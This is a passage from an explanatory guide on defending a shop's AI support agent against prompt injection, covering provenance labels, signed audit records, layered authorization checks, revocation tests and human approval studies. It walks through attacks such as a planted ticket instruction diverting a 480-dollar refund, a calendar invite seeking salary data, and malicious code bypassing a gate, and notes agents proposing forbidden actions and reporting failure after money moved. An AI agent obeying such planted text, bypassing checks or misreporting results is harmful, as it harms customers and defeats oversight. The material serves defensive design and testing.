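To reduce label creep, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimate which inputs a model's output used. Their tool uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to what the model writes next. With a target of missing 1% of true connections between inputs and outputs, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the label creep, and no attack got past the integrity rules.

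Whenever Sightline misses a true connection, a warning label is lost. The 1% is an average for calls like those the team used to set the threshold, so it may not hold for attackers, who deliberately write unusual text. If Girrens and Wang are right that legitimate tasks often do depend on outside data, SPA would also still reject most of the plans it rejects now, even with more precise labels.

Labels can also pass between agents. In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another through a control layer that kept the label, and the layer blocked the second agent's call. The protection doesn't cover an agent that rephrases the text and sends it over a channel outside that layer. The shop's A2A messages to the carrier are outside it unless both companies agree on a label and enforce it.

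### A useful audit record

Even a shop that doesn't block calls by source should record the sources, so that it can find out afterwards why a refund went to the wrong account. The authorization gate is a good place to write the record because it has the call, the user and the policy. For a legitimate refund, the record might be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:12:04Z",
  "previous_record": "(hash of the record before this one)",
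  "principals": {"user": "ana", "agent": "support-agent"},
  "task": {"run_id": "run-88",
           "request": "Refund 80 dollars on order 1042 to the customer's new account"},
  "policy_version": "refunds-17",
  "call": {"server": "https://refunds.shop.example/mcp", "tool": "issue_refund",
           "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 80, "destination": "ACC-219"}},
  "sources": {
    "order_id":    {"from": "request", "method": "exact match"},
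    "amount":      {"from": "request", "method": "exact match"},
    "destination": {"from": "look_up_account, result 2", "method": "exact match"}},
  "decision": "ALLOW",
  "result_hash": "(hash of the refund server's reply)"
}
```

In the attacker's version, the source of `destination` would be the ticket. `method` distinguishes a match that code found from a model's guess, which deserves less weight. The record should list every place where code finds the value, or note that it found none. The gate should write the decision before the call runs and add the result afterwards. An allowed call with no recorded result would then show that something failed partway through.

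The policy version matters because the shop may have changed its limits by the time anyone investigates. Documents can change too, so their versions also matter. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a supplier using an outdated risk threshold, with no record of which version it had read. The paper's software logs the exact version of each document an agent uses. Customers can add to a ticket at any time, so the shop should keep a copy of the ticket text the agent read.

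Some of this may become standard. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an August Internet-Draft written with MCP in mind, defines a signed record of who made a decision, which tool it concerned, the outcome and the time. Anyone with the public key can check the record without contacting the issuer. The shop would still want to record the tool's arguments and their sources.

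#### What a signature proves

If the gate signs each record, the signature settles some questions and leaves others open:

| Claim | Does the signature prove it? | What the shop also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's key signed this record, and nobody has altered it since | Yes | The gate's genuine public key |
| The account came from the customer database | No | The saved tool result, to repeat the match |
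| The customer received the money | No | The payment company's records |
| No records are missing | No | The link to the previous record, and a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere |
| The customer was entitled to the refund | No | The order and the warehouse's return record |

If the shop has kept the refund server's reply, the result hash shows only that it is the reply the gate received, not that the reply was true. Signed completion blocks in delegation tokens have the same limit.

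Linking each record to the one before it exposes a deletion from the middle of the log. Someone could still delete the most recent records without breaking any links, so the shop needs a copy of the latest hash on another system.

*RAILS* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, makes the point in the table's last row about MCP. A log of tool calls can be authentic and complete, with every argument of the right type, even when the agents failed to do what they agreed to do.

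The signing key also needs protection from the agent. If the gate runs in the same process as Ana's agent and an attacker takes over that process, the attacker can sign a false record that traces the stolen refund to the customer database. A separate service should hold the key and write the log, and the refund server should keep its own record of each payment so the two can be compared.

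## Combining the checks and testing the result

The refund server's payment records can expose a forged log, but only after the money has been paid. To prevent a bad payment, the shop needs checks in several places, because no single place both has all the information and covers every route.

### Six places for a check

The September 2026 review by Surapani and colleagues compares six places. The examples here come from the shop:

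| Place | Information available | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and arguments | A call to a forbidden tool or with a forbidden amount | Calls that reach the tool another way |
| In the orchestrator, such as LangGraph | The task, the earlier steps and, if the developer records them, the sources of the text | A refund that Ana didn't request | Calls from outside the framework |
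| Around the tool | The arguments | A refund over the limit, whichever agent calls the tool | The reason for the call, and hidden effects of the tool |
| At a gateway | The token, the tool and the arguments | A forbidden call to any server behind the gateway | The task, and whether a ticket prompted the call |
| At the operating system | Files, network addresses and processes | A connection to an unapproved address | A wrong refund sent over an approved connection |
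| In the target service | The token, the request and the service's own records | A refund larger than the order, by any route | The task and any earlier agents, unless the token names them |

A check near the model has the most information about the task, but other code in the program can bypass it. A check in the refund server is much harder to bypass, but it usually receives only a credential and a request. The review therefore recommends using several layers of checks.

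It illustrates the trade-off with an attack on a calendar assistant. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to an outside address.

1. The system permits the assistant to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, and the system labels the invitations as untrusted.
3. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The check denies this because HR records are outside the task and the request came from untrusted text.
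4. The assistant tries to send an email. The check denies this too, because the task didn't include sending anything.
5. The system logs the decision. The user can confirm the denial, narrow the request or approve it once.

Neither denial depends on recognizing the planted text as an attack. A check in the orchestrator has the information to make both decisions. A gateway in front of the email service would receive a valid token and an outside recipient, so it would have to either block all outside email or let this message through. But if a sub-agent contacted the email service directly, the orchestrator's check would never run, and only the service could refuse. Surapani and colleagues constructed this trace by hand, so it explains their reasoning but isn't a test result.

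### Seven requirements and three configurations

The review also proposes seven requirements and rates three configurations against them: an MCP server with OAuth inside one company; Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud platform; and an A2A workflow between two companies that share no login system, policy language or logs.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | A2A between companies |
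|---|---|---|---|
| Every action is traceable to a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation states its limits explicitly | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Authority never grows when an agent passes it on | None | None | None |
| The task limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted tools | None | None | None |
| Authority expires and can be revoked | Substantial | Substantial | None |
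| An independent check runs before every call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit records resist tampering and name a responsible person | Partial | Substantial | None |

These ratings are the authors' judgements from a review of 89 sources, many of them preprints. Two authors rated each configuration separately and then settled their differences. They didn't test any of the configurations, and they constructed the A2A example themselves rather than taking it from a real deployment. "None" means that they found no suitable mechanism in the sources they read.

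Some of the review's ratings are debatable. It marks MCP down for tokens that don't identify the human user, but an ordinary login token like Ana's does identify her. The Bedrock Agents rating covers Amazon's general permission system and leaves out the AgentCore rules that check a call's arguments. The diagnosis behind the ratings is more convincing, which is that components pass each other a credential but not a description of the task.

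For one agent with fixed tools inside one company, Surapani and colleagues treat traceability and the independent check as essential, and audit records as important. The other requirements can come later. Ana's refunds fit that single-agent case, but all seven requirements apply to her request to the carrier.

### Ana's two refunds and the pickup

Suppose Ana fills in a form requesting an 80-dollar refund to the original payer of order 1042 and a pickup for Tuesday. Ordinary code saves the form and starts the run under her identity. The agent reads the ticket, including the planted instruction, and proposes three calls.

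The first is the 80-dollar refund. The gate in LangGraph compares it with the form, finds a match and attaches an idempotency key. The gateway verifies Ana's token and applies her limits, which are a maximum of 200 dollars and payment only to the original payer. It then exchanges the token for one that names Ana and the agent and works only at the refund server. The refund server, which accepts requests only from the gateway, checks Ana's limits again. It also looks up the order to confirm that the shop still owes the customer at least 80 dollars for the returned items. Then it pays the refund and records the payment.

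The second call is the attacker's 480-dollar refund. The gate denies it because neither the amount nor the account matches the form. The model receives an error message and continues with the ticket. The call never reaches the gateway, but the gate logs the denial and records that the account number came from the ticket.

The third call books the pickup. The tool takes only an order number and a date, and the gate confirms that both match the form. Ordinary code writes the message and sends it to the carrier's approved address with a token that permits creating returns but not redirecting parcels. The carrier verifies the token and creates a task. It checks the token again when its agent calls the booking tool, then returns a label and a pickup time. If the carrier wants a surcharge, the task pauses until Ana approves the amount in her own application.

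A network rule also prevents the agent's machine from contacting unapproved addresses.

### Removing one check at a time

| Check removed | Wrong action that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The gate's comparison with the form | A planted instruction refunds 150 dollars on order 1077, which has an open return but which Ana never mentioned |
| The order lookup | The customer decides to keep a 30-dollar item, and the shop still refunds 80 dollars instead of 50 |
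| The idempotency key | The connection fails after a 30-dollar partial refund, and a retry pays it again |
| The gateway's copy of Ana's limits | None, because the refund server repeats them |
| The refund server's copy of Ana's limits | None, because every request has to pass the gateway |
| Both copies of Ana's limits | Malicious code in the agent's program avoids the gate and refunds a 480-dollar return to the attacker's account |
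| The network rule | Malicious code in the agent's program sends customers' tickets to an outside address |
| The pickup tool's fixed arguments, so that the model writes the message | A planted instruction makes the carrier collect a different order |
| The fixed arguments and the carrier token's narrow scope | A planted instruction makes the carrier redirect another parcel to 9 Mill Lane |

One wrong action is possible even with every check in place. Malicious code in the agent's program could bypass the gate and use Ana's token to request the 150-dollar refund through the gateway. The gateway and the refund server would allow it because the amount is within her limits and neither has the form.

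A transaction token containing the form's order number and amount would close this gap if the refund server checked the token. A separate program would have to pass the form to the service that issues the token, because malicious code in the agent's program could alter the form.

Overlapping checks also make testing harder. If a tester sends the 480-dollar refund and the system denies it, at least one check works, but the others could all be broken. The shop should therefore test each check with its backups turned off, using a test account at the payment company.

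### Testing the integration

#### Every route passes a check

The shop first lists every route through which its software could trigger a payment or a pickup. These include each tool node and subgraph, direct function calls, local MCP servers, resumed runs and direct connections to the refund server. A tester then sends a forbidden request along each route and checks the payment company's test account for any effect. The agent's reply isn't reliable evidence, because a model can output a failure message after the money has moved.

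After a day of ordinary test traffic, the shop can also check that each payment has a recorded "allow" decision. A payment without one took a route that is missing from the list.

Moving a check means repeating these tests. Mellafe Zuvic describes three places for the ScopeGate policy check: inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. The check should give the same protection in all three, provided that every call with side effects passes through it, but the published tests cover only the check inside the application.

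#### A policy failure denies the call

The tester submits the legitimate 80-dollar refund while the policy service is switched off, then while it responds too slowly, and then while it returns an empty or garbled answer. The shop should pay nothing in any of these cases. The test uses a legitimate refund because a forbidden one might fail for another reason.

Some gates deliberately do the opposite. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), if a gate causes an error, the surrounding software records it and lets the call run, so that bugs in the gate don't block legitimate work. That may be acceptable for a calendar lookup, but not for a refund.

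#### Revocation takes effect within a stated time

Suppose the shop promises that an agent loses access within 60 seconds. The tester sends small refunds continuously through every gateway, disables the agent at 10:05:00, and checks that no payment goes through after 10:06:00. Some refunds should still be in progress at 10:05, because those are the hardest to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with a protocol that certifies when no listed holder and no transfer already under way can still use a revoked permission.

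A message that says "revocation received" is not enough. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during the test period.

Their main test had eight gateways in two groups of four, each group with its own receiver. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 test calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 trials and on a second set of machines. The figure of about half follows from how the team divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in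 practice.

Liu and colleagues then let an agent choose its own calls on ten tasks. When revocation worked, the gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the fault, 344 calls went through and caused 145 changes.

#### A sub-agent cannot exceed its parent

The logistics agent may read orders and book pickups until 10:30, spend up to 500 cents and hand work over once more. The tester makes it request a refund permission, a later expiry time and a larger budget, and then attempt a second handover. Each attempt should fail. The tester also starts ten helpers at the same moment, each trying to spend 100 cents, and their total spending should stop at 500 cents.

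The permitted work has to succeed as well. In one test scenario from the review by Surapani and colleagues, a sub-agent tries to save a report in its assigned folder and then to write somewhere else. The system passes only if it allows the first write and blocks the second.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions executed | Forbidden actions that took effect, as a share of attack attempts |
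| Legitimate calls denied | Denials as a share of all legitimate calls |
| Tasks completed | The share completed without an attack, with and without the checks |
| Added delay | The median and the slowest 5% of calls |
| Approvals requested | The number per task, how long people took, and how many they approved |

Surapani and colleagues single out wrongly denied calls because studies almost always omit them. Counting these calls matters because a gate that denied everything would have a perfect security score.

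Tests need to count the forbidden actions an agent attempts separately from those that take effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran a small agent based on Llama 3.1 through 120 attacks. The agent proposed a forbidden action in 58 of them, both with and without a gate. The action took effect in 52 runs without the gate and six with it, so counting only proposals would have made the gate look useless.

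Separate averages can also hide failures. If 90 of 100 runs complete their task and 85 use the minimum permissions, the number that do both could be anywhere from 75 to 85. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) therefore reports a joint score:

```
joint score = (runs that complete the task with the minimum permissions) / (all runs)
```

### What strict checks cost

Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that tracks which data went into each file. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but a planted instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a check on the final call alone would let the report through.

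This gate only slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120 with one model and from 110 to 106 with a second. Each check added a median delay of 24 milliseconds. But the gate blocks any action it has too little information to evaluate, and when the researchers withheld some of its records, task completion dropped to 76.7%. Better records might therefore help the shop more than looser rules. Both models were small and old, and the attacks followed prepared templates.

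Disagreement between checks can block legitimate work too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a system with a policy gate and a sandbox completed 48 of 54 legitimate tasks. According to the paper, the other six failed because the gate permitted writing to the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox permitted only the session's own folder. The shop would have the same problem if someone raised Ana's limit at the gateway but not at the refund server. Both should load their limits from one policy file.

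#### Approvals

Asking a person to decide uncertain cases can fail because people approve many bad requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Better prompts help. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

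| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

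With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because they rarely see an attack and may stop looking for one.

Letting users write their own rules does not easily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved every action, another answered only the questions a model passed on to them, and the third began by writing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

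| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The difference from the first group is fairly solid, but the difference from the second was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the "excessive" actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 rule-writers who were asked about it approved.

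The shop should therefore decide as much as it can with fixed rules and ask Ana only about the rest. She doesn't need to approve an 80-dollar refund that she has just entered in a form, and the shop shouldn't ask her about a 480-dollar refund that she has no authority to approve. It makes more sense to ask her about a 15-dollar surcharge from the carrier, because that decision depends on her judgement and the prompt can show the amount, the order and the reason together.
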